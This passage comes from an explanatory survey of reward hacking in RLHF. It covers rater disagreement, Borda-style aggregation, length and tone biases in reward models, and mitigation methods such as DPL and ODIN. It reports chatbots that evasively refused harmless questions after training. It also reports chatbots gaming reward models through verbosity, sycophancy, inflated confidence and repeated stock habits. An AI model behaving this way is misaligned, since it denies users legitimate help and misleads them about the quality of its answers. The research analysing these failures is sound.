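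The assumption that evaluation is incomplete is plausible for language models. But a single score can combine many qualities, so Wang and Huang go too far when they argue that a reward model with one score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the model is. Their own formula for what the developers want is a single number, a weighted sum of all the qualities, and training a system on exactly that number would give it no incentive to neglect any of them. Real reward models fall short because their scores weight the qualities wrongly or leave some out.

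The effort budget is harder to apply to a chatbot, which doesn't divide its hours between accuracy and tact. It does have limited computation, but the same reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang, who report no experiments, accept that such overlaps weaken the effect but argue that some neglect remains unless the overlap is perfect.

They also predict that agents with more tools will hack more, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need their own checks. If every pair interacts, ten tools bring at least 55 dimensions of quality and twenty bring at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of dimensions it covers tends to zero. But this share counts every dimension equally, however little it matters, so falling coverage need not mean a large loss.

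Limited rating criteria aren't the only possible cause of reward hacking in the model either. In the example of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, so the reward model over-rewards user satisfaction. This can happen even if accuracy is on the list of criteria, because the problem is the raters' limited ability to judge it, which enters the model through $r_i$ rather than through a missing dimension. The model doesn't represent disagreement between evaluators, because it has only one set of true weights.

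## Helpful and harmless labels in one dataset: when raters want different things

The cleaning robot had a single owner with one set of values, but preference data usually come from many people, who may want different things from a chatbot or may be following different instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known dataset of this kind, built by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots. Crowdworkers did one of two jobs. Some asked a chatbot for help with ordinary tasks and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. Others tried to provoke it into bad behaviour, such as planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer, and the other counted as preferred. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful"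 meant.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when someone asks for something dangerous, because the most helpful answer is often the most harmful. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one kind of label did much worse than chance at predicting the other kind.

A reward model takes a question and an answer as input, but not the instructions the rater followed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the label but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is another example, as is anything shown to the rater but not given to the model. Momentary lapses of judgement count too, so the term is broader than subjectivity.

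In their notation, $u(a,z)$ is the value of answer $a$ in hidden context $z$. The preference data reveal only how often one answer beats another across all contexts, with ties counting half:

$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac12 \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big].$$

### How a reward model combines conflicting preferences

Suppose a user asks how to get into a colleague's locked filing cabinet. Answer A gives full lock-picking instructions, B suggests asking the building manager for a key, and C refuses. Sixty percent of raters judge by helpfulness and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% judge by harmlessness and rank them B, C, A, because B offers a legitimate route.

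One way to combine these rankings is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every option ranked below it. The average points per rater are

$$A = 0.6\times 2 = 1.2,\qquad B = 0.6\times 1 + 0.4\times 2 = 1.4,\qquad C = 0.4\times 1 = 0.4.$$

Answer B ranks first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers the same way, assuming unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any answer any score.

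This happens because the best-fitting scores make each answer's total predicted win rate match its actual total. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, so its total, called its Borda score, is 1.2. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their actual totals. In this example, the fitted model puts B 0.31 points above A and C 1.24 points below A, so it predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, when B actually wins only 40%. Three scores can't reproduce all three win rates here, and the model puts A and B in the wrong order because that fits the other pairs better.

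If the developers remove C from the data, A scores 0.6 points and B scores 0.4, so A comes first. The raters' opinions of A and B haven't changed, but B has lost the easy wins over C that raised its total. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the difference. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the chatbot started out equally likely to give either answer. The ideal policy then gives B about 21 times as often as A when C is in the data, and A about 58 times as often as B when it isn't.

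The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would drop to 0.8 and A would win with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which is well known in voting theory, but they don't show that raters act on it. Raters would have to know how the developers use their labels to vote this way.

### How much people care

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of the users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 10 to the rest. It is worth 1.2 on average, but users prefer answers without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns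 to leave it out.

Casper and colleagues' example of the evaluator who often overlooks an answer's merit works the same way. They add that learning from comparisons favours a high median over a high average.

A reward model can fail to rank options by their average value even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of raters value the first option at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value the second at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values the third at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. The first option wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, and the second beats the third 90% of the time, so the majority agrees with the averages in every pair. But the second option wins 65% of its comparisons overall and the first only 60%, so the reward model ranks the second one highest.

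No algorithm can always recover raters' average values from comparisons alone, because different averages can produce identical data. Suppose an option is compared with an alternative that all raters value at 0. If half of the raters value the option at 3 and half at −1, it wins half of its comparisons and its average value is 1. If half value it at 1 and half at −3, it also wins half, but its average value is −1.

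The order does match the averages if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to the value of every answer. Such variation is close to the random error that mostly averages out. The damage comes from disagreement concentrated on particular answers, such as those about grants or locks.

Asking for numerical ratings would in theory recover raters' average preference, but Casper and colleagues warn that people's ratings are often poorly calibrated and less consistent between annotators than comparisons. The average isn't always the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it gives more weight to people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

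### Training on the two kinds of label

When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on Anthropic's original labels, a model could usually infer from the prompt the hidden context, which was whether the goal was helpfulness or harmlessness. Most prompts in the helpfulness data were ordinary requests, and most in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke the chatbot. This fits the earlier results of Bai and colleagues, whose reward models trained on both kinds of label learned to favour helpful answers where appropriate and polite refusals of harmful requests. Their larger models were also much less sensitive to the proportions of the two kinds of label.

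To hide the goal properly, Siththaranjan and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite goal. They then trained separate reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels and both combined, starting from Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2.

They also trained models by their own method, distributional preference learning (DPL), which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. One version predicts a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and treats each comparison as a draw from both answers' curves:

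$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten score levels. If people disagree about an answer, its range should be wide, and more data won't necessarily narrow it. From the ranges, the researchers calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from hidden context.

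| Training labels | Accuracy on helpfulness, standard model | $r^2$, bell curve | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.6% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 49.5% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 68.2% | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Accuracy here is how often the model gave the higher score to the answer that human raters had chosen as more helpful. The standard model's accuracy was 4.4 percentage points lower with mixed labels than with helpfulness labels alone. Mixing the labels also lowered $r^2$ in both versions of DPL, so the method detected that something was missing without any input specifying what it was.

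However, $r^2$ can't show what is missing. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original labels only 63% of the time when judging by the same goal, and its mistakes count as hidden context, as a conflict of goals does. $r^2$ also depends on the version of the method. A bell-curve model trained on both goals has the same $r^2$ as a categorical model trained on harmlessness alone.

Predicting a range didn't by itself improve accuracy, which was 68.4% for the bell curve and 66.2% for the categorical version. But scoring each answer by the low end of its range made the reward models less likely to favour the harmful answer on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one, with little or no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

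Pessimism settles the disagreement in favour of whoever likes an answer least. That is sensible for lock-picking instructions, but it could again remove the Pell Grant information, which most users find slightly annoying.

### Why raters disagree

Anthropic's dataset has a conflict built into its instructions. Raters given the same instructions also disagree, and the agreement rates that Casper and colleagues collected from papers published in 2020 and 2022 don't show why. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the reasons in two datasets with several annotators per pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

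The researchers read samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes, of which a pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one unclear request, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server's qualities, and the other imitated its command prompt. People also disagreed about refusals. In MultiPref, a fifth of the disagreements involved a choice between two refusals.

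Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes. The table supports this, with some caveats. The researchers inferred the causes from the text and agreed moderately with each other about them. Errors contributed to up to a quarter of the disagreements, and annotators may have missed them or judged them differently, which would be a matter of how qualified the annotators were. Disagreement over an unclear request isn't quite a difference in taste either, because two annotators might agree once they knew what the user meant.

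Under the Bradley–Terry model, evenly divided labels should give two answers similar scores, but Zhang and colleagues found that this doesn't carry over to new pairs. Their reward models scored divisive pairs about as far apart as pairs on which people agreed. They then tested whether a small score gap could be used to detect disagreement, by measuring how often the gap was smaller for a divisive pair than for an agreed one. It was smaller 44% to 49% of the time for the standard models they trained, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

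Models that predicted a range of scores did better, at 55% to 65%, but they are still too unreliable to settle individual cases. The original bell-curve method also performed worse here than in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiments. It predicted individual annotators' choices 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. A modified version that also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference reached 66% and 68%.

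### Labels with no preference behind them

Some labels may not express a preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. When a political scientist asked the same people about the same issues months apart, many answers were close to random.

The paper looks for this pattern in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. It examines 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. In 25 of them, the researchers judged that the person had nothing to have a preference about. For example, one person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, people seemed to have formed a judgement on the spot. One person gave 87 and later 54 to a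 neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so they are not a random sample of labels. Across all pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person rated in PRISM, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of pairs. People also rated each answer on its own, and they may be more consistent when they compare two answers side by side.

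Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such labels lean in one direction, so they don't average out as random labels mostly would. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results don't establish that the remaining annotators' verdicts are more accurate. Someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent, which could also explain why the more consistent annotators gave higher ratings. The researchers also leave open whether removing the least consistent annotators would improve a reward model.

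Consistency checks also miss disagreement caused by vague instructions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can rate consistently, so their disagreement looks like a difference in values. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who could interpret the word for themselves, may have disagreed in this way. Clearer rating criteria would help with such cases, but not with real differences in taste.

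### What turns disagreement into reward hacking

Disagreement between raters makes the reward model's target contestable, but it isn't reward hacking by itself. Hacking lowers the true reward, and when raters want different things, there is no single true reward until someone decides how to weigh their preferences. A chatbot that learns to give answer B about the filing cabinet gives the harmlessness raters their first choice and the helpfulness raters their second, and many developers would be happy with that. Training that removes the Pell Grant information from the admissions chatbot's answers raises the proxy reward. This is a hack if the developers want the greatest average benefit, because it lowers the true reward, but the training has worked if they want to please as many users as possible.

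Under the theorem's conditions, disagreement alone also can't make the reward model prefer an answer to one that every rater likes better. Each rater prefers the better answer to the worse one and to everything the worse one beats, so the better answer must have a higher Borda score. Accurate labels from people who disagree can still lead to an unfair compromise.

The policy gives such an answer only if something else goes wrong. The reward model has to learn a feature, such as refusing, from the contested cases and reward it where no rater would want it. The policy then has to produce that feature in those places, and the penalty for departing from the original chatbot has to be too weak to stop it.

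Anthropic's chatbot may have gone through these steps. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that the assistant trained on human labels often refused to answer controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could also keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests. Although refusing a dangerous request satisfies the harmlessness raters, no raters want the assistant to evade harmless questions later in the same conversation.

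This is the developers' explanation, though, not an experimental result. The rating criteria may also be at fault. Crowdworkers in the harmlessness task had to pick the more harmful answer, so they would almost never pick an evasive one, however useless it was. For the comparisons in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The researchers say this narrowed the gap in harmlessness scores between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained on both goals. The instructions therefore made a difference, even though the conflict between the goals remained.

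The way Anthropic collected the data may also have contributed. The earlier paper notes that conversations in the harmlessness task tended to get worse as they went on, because crowdworkers kept picking the more harmful answer. This was useful for exploring bad behaviour but probably not for teaching a model to behave well.

*Constitutional AI* replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from an AI evaluator that followed a short list of written principles. It also added an earlier stage in which the chatbot criticised and revised its own answers. The resulting chatbot explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them. Since the evaluator, the criteria and the training all changed, we can't tell from the improvement which of them had caused the problem.

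### Separate scores for groups and individuals

If one score can't represent everyone, developers could train several reward models. This is simple for Anthropic's data because developers know which goal each rater had. They can train one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then decide how to combine the scores. The goals still conflict, but the developers choose the weights themselves instead of letting the proportions of the data set them.

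Disagreement between raters is harder to handle when nobody knows which groups the raters fall into. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that a mixture of reward functions can't be identified from binary preferences without additional context. Developers therefore need to record who gave each label, or something else about the rater, and to collect enough labels to tell a group's values from its mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies hate-speech labels, had three annotators for each post and acknowledges that this was too few. When two outvoted the third, the third might have had a different standard or misread the post.

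Developers must also decide how to treat the groups once they have found them. One method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the policy for whichever group is worst off. If Borda points measure how satisfied people are in the filing-cabinet example, answers A and C each leave one group with 0 points, while B gives everyone at least 1, so the method would choose B regardless of the groups' sizes. It would also protect the low-income students, but it would protect a small group with unreasonable demands just as much. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that even methods like this can reduce several acceptable answers to one.

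When the request itself is unclear, the chatbot could ask what the user wants, but AI evaluators may discourage this. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on unclear prompts, an AI judge scored answers that covered several interpretations at 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked for clarification at 6.94. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to ask less often.

Modelling each user individually suits the most common disagreements, which are about length and format. It suits harmfulness much less well, because the harm can fall on someone other than the user, as when someone uses lock-picking instructions to open another person's cabinet. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that ordinary comparisons give annotators no way to distinguish what they personally prefer from what they think would be good for the public.

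A personal reward model also needs a stable preference to learn, and the person who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 didn't have one. The model has fewer labels, so random errors affect it more. It can also be hacked. If a user can't tell that a confident answer about leftover rice is wrong, a reward model fitted only to her choices will learn her mistake, with no labels from better-informed people to correct it.

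## Longer answers: when a visible feature stands in for quality

Zhang and colleagues found that when annotators disagree about two answers, they often disagree about length. Overall, though, annotators tend to choose the longer answer. *ODIN* describes verbosity as the most common form of reward hacking in practice, with chatbots writing longer answers after training that look more detailed but are not better. Length is easy to measure, so researchers can trace it from the labels through the reward model to the policy.

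### From a small lean in the labels to much longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured length at each step on three datasets. In WebGPT, hired raters compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the labels come from a technical question site, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, and nobody judged them. The model wrote one reply under a prompt such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and that one counts as rejected. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then a chatbot, both with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

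| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Raters | Upvotes | Prompts |
| How often the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations are averages over sets of eight answers to the same question. For the bottom row, the researchers grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, the trained chatbot's answers scored barely higher than the old chatbot's answers of the same length. Few old and new WebGPT answers fell in the same band, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The share not due to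 length was still only 15%. Stack's higher share may partly reflect a cap on length, because its answers were already close to the limit before training.

A 55.7% preference for longer answers can double the length of an answer because the later steps magnify it. A reward model that learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time would score the longer answer 0.23 points higher. Singhal and colleagues trained with $\beta = 0.04$. At that setting, if two answers were equally likely at first, the ideal policy gives the longer one about 300 times as often as the shorter one.

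It is harder to establish whether the longer answers were also better. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting chatbots to the original ones in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The learned reward models achieved 58%, 58% and 63%, so by this test they were about as good as the length formula. The AI judges' own preference for longer answers can't fully explain these results. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the original WebGPT chatbot and kept the longest, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, although it was longer on average (141 tokens) than the answers of the chatbot trained on length (118). Training for length seems to have changed the content as well. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the chatbot from padding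 its answers with repetition, so it lengthened them with more description.

### What a single preference score records

People giving an overall score can reward length, among other features, in place of quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important, and a separate group to check the same answers for ten kinds of error. A regression then estimated how much each kind lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misreporting of material supplied in the request lowered it much less, so an answer could contain a falsehood and still score well. Overall scores also rose with length until answers became repetitive.

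The researchers then varied the tone by giving chatbots hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of answers themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Answers with factual errors, by crowdworkers | By the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
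| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the authoritative ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The crowdworkers' mistakes are systematic because they depend on the answer's tone. The researchers' own figures are rough, since they checked 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, about 60 for each, and knew what they were looking for. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for sampling error to explain.

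More assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may not have caused the higher scores, since people may perceive good answers as more assertive. Their evidence that training increases assertiveness is weaker still. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other chatbots whose answers people rated equally good, but those chatbots differed from it in many other ways.

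### A separate score for length

Developers who know that their labels favour longer answers can try to stop the policy from learning to write them. Singhal and colleagues raised the KL penalty, deducted reward for length and skipped updates on very long answers. These measures often shortened the answers, but where training still worked, the answers were still longer than before training and earned less reward than under the ordinary method. *ODIN* instead removes length from the reward model and leaves the policy's training unchanged.

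ODIN gives the reward model two output layers, or heads, instead of one, so every answer gets a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Training fits their sum to the raters' choices:

$$\mathcal{L}^{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w)+r^L(x,y_w)-r^Q(x,y_l)-r^L(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This term doesn't determine which head learns what. A second term does, using the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between each score and the number of tokens $L(y)$, calculated over a batch of answers:

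$$\mathcal{L}^{L}(y) = \big|\rho(r^Q, L(y))\big| - \rho(r^L, L(y))$$

It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no linear relation to length and the length score follows length perfectly. A third term, $\mathcal{L}^{O} = |W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, multiplies the two heads' weights together. It is zero when the weights are at right angles, so that the heads read different directions in the model's internal representation of the answer. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both of these terms while measuring nothing, and ODIN normalises the weights to rule that out. The full loss is

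$$\mathcal{L}^{R} + \lambda_L\big[\mathcal{L}^{L}(y_w)+\mathcal{L}^{L}(y_l)\big] + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}^{O},$$

with both constants set to 1. After training the reward model, developers discard the length head and train the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The chosen answer was longer in 66% of the test set pairs.

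| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of score with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN removes the correlation between score and length with almost no loss of accuracy. Judging from the bottom two rows, however, it still picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the raters. ODIN calculates its correlation over a batch that mixes many questions, so its score can have no correlation with length across all answers and still favour the longer of two answers to the same question.

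The researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to compare each chatbot with the one they had started from. They calculated a win score, $50 + 100\,(n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}})/n$, where 50 means no better and no worse. GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, so a high win score could just mean that a chatbot had become wordier. They therefore trained many chatbots with different settings, plotted win score against average length, and compared the best that each method achieved at a given length. From 210 tokens upwards (the starting chatbot averaged 220), the best ODIN chatbots scored higher than the best chatbots trained on an ordinary reward model, although the researchers had spent more computation on tuning the ordinary-reward chatbots and had allowed them length penalties. The advantage held for two reinforcement learning algorithms.

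Eight college students also compared chatbots whose answers were similar in average length, and preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths tested. Their guidelines were to value brevity and mark down detail that didn't help understanding, so the result applies to readers who share that standard.

### When the extra words matter

Some questions need long answers. A correct answer about leftover rice has to mention that reheating doesn't destroy the toxin, and an answer that omits this is shorter and worse. If good answers are somewhat longer than bad ones on average, a quality score with no correlation to length must underrate some good answers.

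Out of every 100 pairs, ODIN gets about three fewer right than the ordinary model where raters chose the longer answer, and about two more right where they chose the shorter one. It may have lost three sound judgements or stopped copying three raters who were impressed by length, and the labels don't show which. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this point in *RRM*. If quality and length rise together perfectly in the data, a model of raters who care only about quality predicts exactly the same choices as a model of raters who also care about length.

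They address this by adding comparisons that no rater made, using answers borrowed from other questions. An answer to the question asked beats a borrowed answer regardless of length, and two borrowed answers tie. A feature that impresses raters whatever the question then stops predicting the winner. Chatbots trained with this reward model won 52.5% of comparisons on a benchmark that adjusts for length, up from 33.5% with an ordinary reward model. But a reward model can learn to spot irrelevant answers and still use length to choose between two relevant ones. Singhal and colleagues had tried a similar addition, and on WebGPT it cut the correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35 without hurting accuracy.

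They also tried balancing the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often for every difference in length. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On Stack, it fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the chatbot trained with that reward model wrote shorter answers than before training (148 tokens against 203). AI judges also preferred it to the chatbot trained on unbalanced data in 57% of comparisons. Balancing the data for length can therefore make a reward model less accurate on the labels and still produce a better chatbot.

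### Suppressing one bias and strengthening another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting for length can reduce the bias toward longer answers but make the chatbot worse in another way. Reward models respond to several surface features that tend to occur together, such as length, confidence and flattery. When developers remove the reward for one, the chatbot can still raise its score through the others.

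They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong public reward model, deducting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the largest, as intended. Over the same range, the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. The penalty caused the rise in confidence and the fall in TriviaQA accuracy, since training without it left both where they had started.

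Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to score well moved from length to confidence. Their experiment fits that explanation but doesn't rule out a simpler one, that the length penalty itself discourages hedging because caveats add words. Under the largest penalty, a ten-token caveat lowers the score by 0.8 points, so training would favor dropping caveats even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's score. Accuracy also fell as answers got shorter, which may be because the chatbot cut words it needed to work out an answer.

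The paper also proves that the usual tests of a corrected reward model, which score a fixed set of answers, can't detect this. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, so the test scores are identical. Only the starting chatbot differs. After training, one chatbot has improved without picking up another bias, one has improved but picked up another bias, one has picked up another bias and got worse, and one has only got worse. To tell these cases apart, developers have to train a chatbot on the corrected reward, or at least select its highest-scoring answers, and then measure several features of the output. None of the 30 published works on correcting biases that the researchers surveyed reported enough to confirm an improvement without another bias.

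One published correction estimates how much of each score can be explained by answer length and subtracts that part. When re-tested on five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 over all answers to a set of general prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of those four the new correlation was larger in size than the original. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of one model's selected answers fell by 3.6 percentage points after the correction.

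### Jargon, lists and vague claims

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models overvalue five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study showed both rewrites to models and to people, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority choice counted as the human preference.

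On average, four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, and they did so more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Disagreement was lowest on lists, at about 15%. The models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly liked lists too. Across all five features, the exaggerated feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. These disagreement rates may partly reflect indifference, because they also count pairs in which the majority saw no difference and the model scored the exaggerated version higher.

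The reward models' training data had a slight bias in the same direction. An answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time, and an answer with a list beat one without a list 65.5% of the time.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers in which neither had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the models on these new examples to keep preferring the originally chosen answer. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length, it fell by only 3.4. Disagreement on lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already favored lists about as much as people did and the new examples trained them to favor lists less. Disagreement on answers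 that agree with the user rose slightly for a similar reason. Scores on a general benchmark for reward models hardly changed. However, the researchers did not train a chatbot on the corrected models, and Lamparth and colleagues consider fixed tests like these insufficient.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, apply their correction while the policy is training. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to patients as a counsellor and, separately, to write short stories. When the reward came only from a preference reward model, it rose throughout training, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 in counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in writing. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training, nearly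 every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

In their method, another language model checks high-scoring outputs for suspicious habits every five training steps and writes a penalty for any it finds. A judge then deducts half a point for each penalised habit in an answer. A penalty lapses when the habit disappears. The final benchmark scores were 3.80 in counselling and 60.5 in writing. The policy can still move to new habits, but the method adds penalties as new habits appear, and it wrote 20 penalties in counselling. Baldo and colleagues also report that retraining the reward model on the habits they found didn't stop the hacking.

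### Vague criteria, hurried raters or an easy cue

Preference-based training could produce long answers in at least three ways. Raters who have to pick the "better" answer may reward thoroughness because nobody asked them to value brevity. Raters in a hurry may take length as a sign of effort because checking the content is slow. Or raters may judge well, but the reward model may rely on length because it is the easiest pattern to find in their choices.

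RLCD provides the clearest evidence that raters aren't the only cause of length bias. No person compared its answers, so neither vague instructions nor haste can have produced the labels, yet its reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.67 with length. Balancing the data so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones lowered the correlation only to 0.62. On WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets with hired raters, balancing lowered it from 0.72 to −0.13. There the reward model seems to have learned the length bias from labels that favored longer answers, although balancing can't show why the raters favored them.

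Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confidently the reward models ranked one answer above the other during training. On most pairs, the two scores stayed close together. The longer answer had been labeled better in most of the pairs the models ranked correctly with high confidence, and worse in most of the pairs they ranked incorrectly with high confidence. This fits a model that learned early to favor length and learned little else, but it could have learned that from biased raters. The comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues better separates rater bias from bias that arises in the model, because people and reward models judged the same pairs. Where the models favored jargon and people didn't, the models' extra preference can't have come from the people who judged those pairs.

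One way to test the effect of vague criteria is to give two groups of raters the same answers and different instructions. Hosking and colleagues did something close to this. They collected overall scores from crowdworkers who had just checked the answers for a list of errors, and from others who had seen no list. The first group's scores tracked nearly every kind of error more closely, so criteria do change what people reward. But explicit criteria weren't enough to make crowdworkers catch factual errors. The instructions defined a factual error and told crowdworkers to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, yet they reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%.

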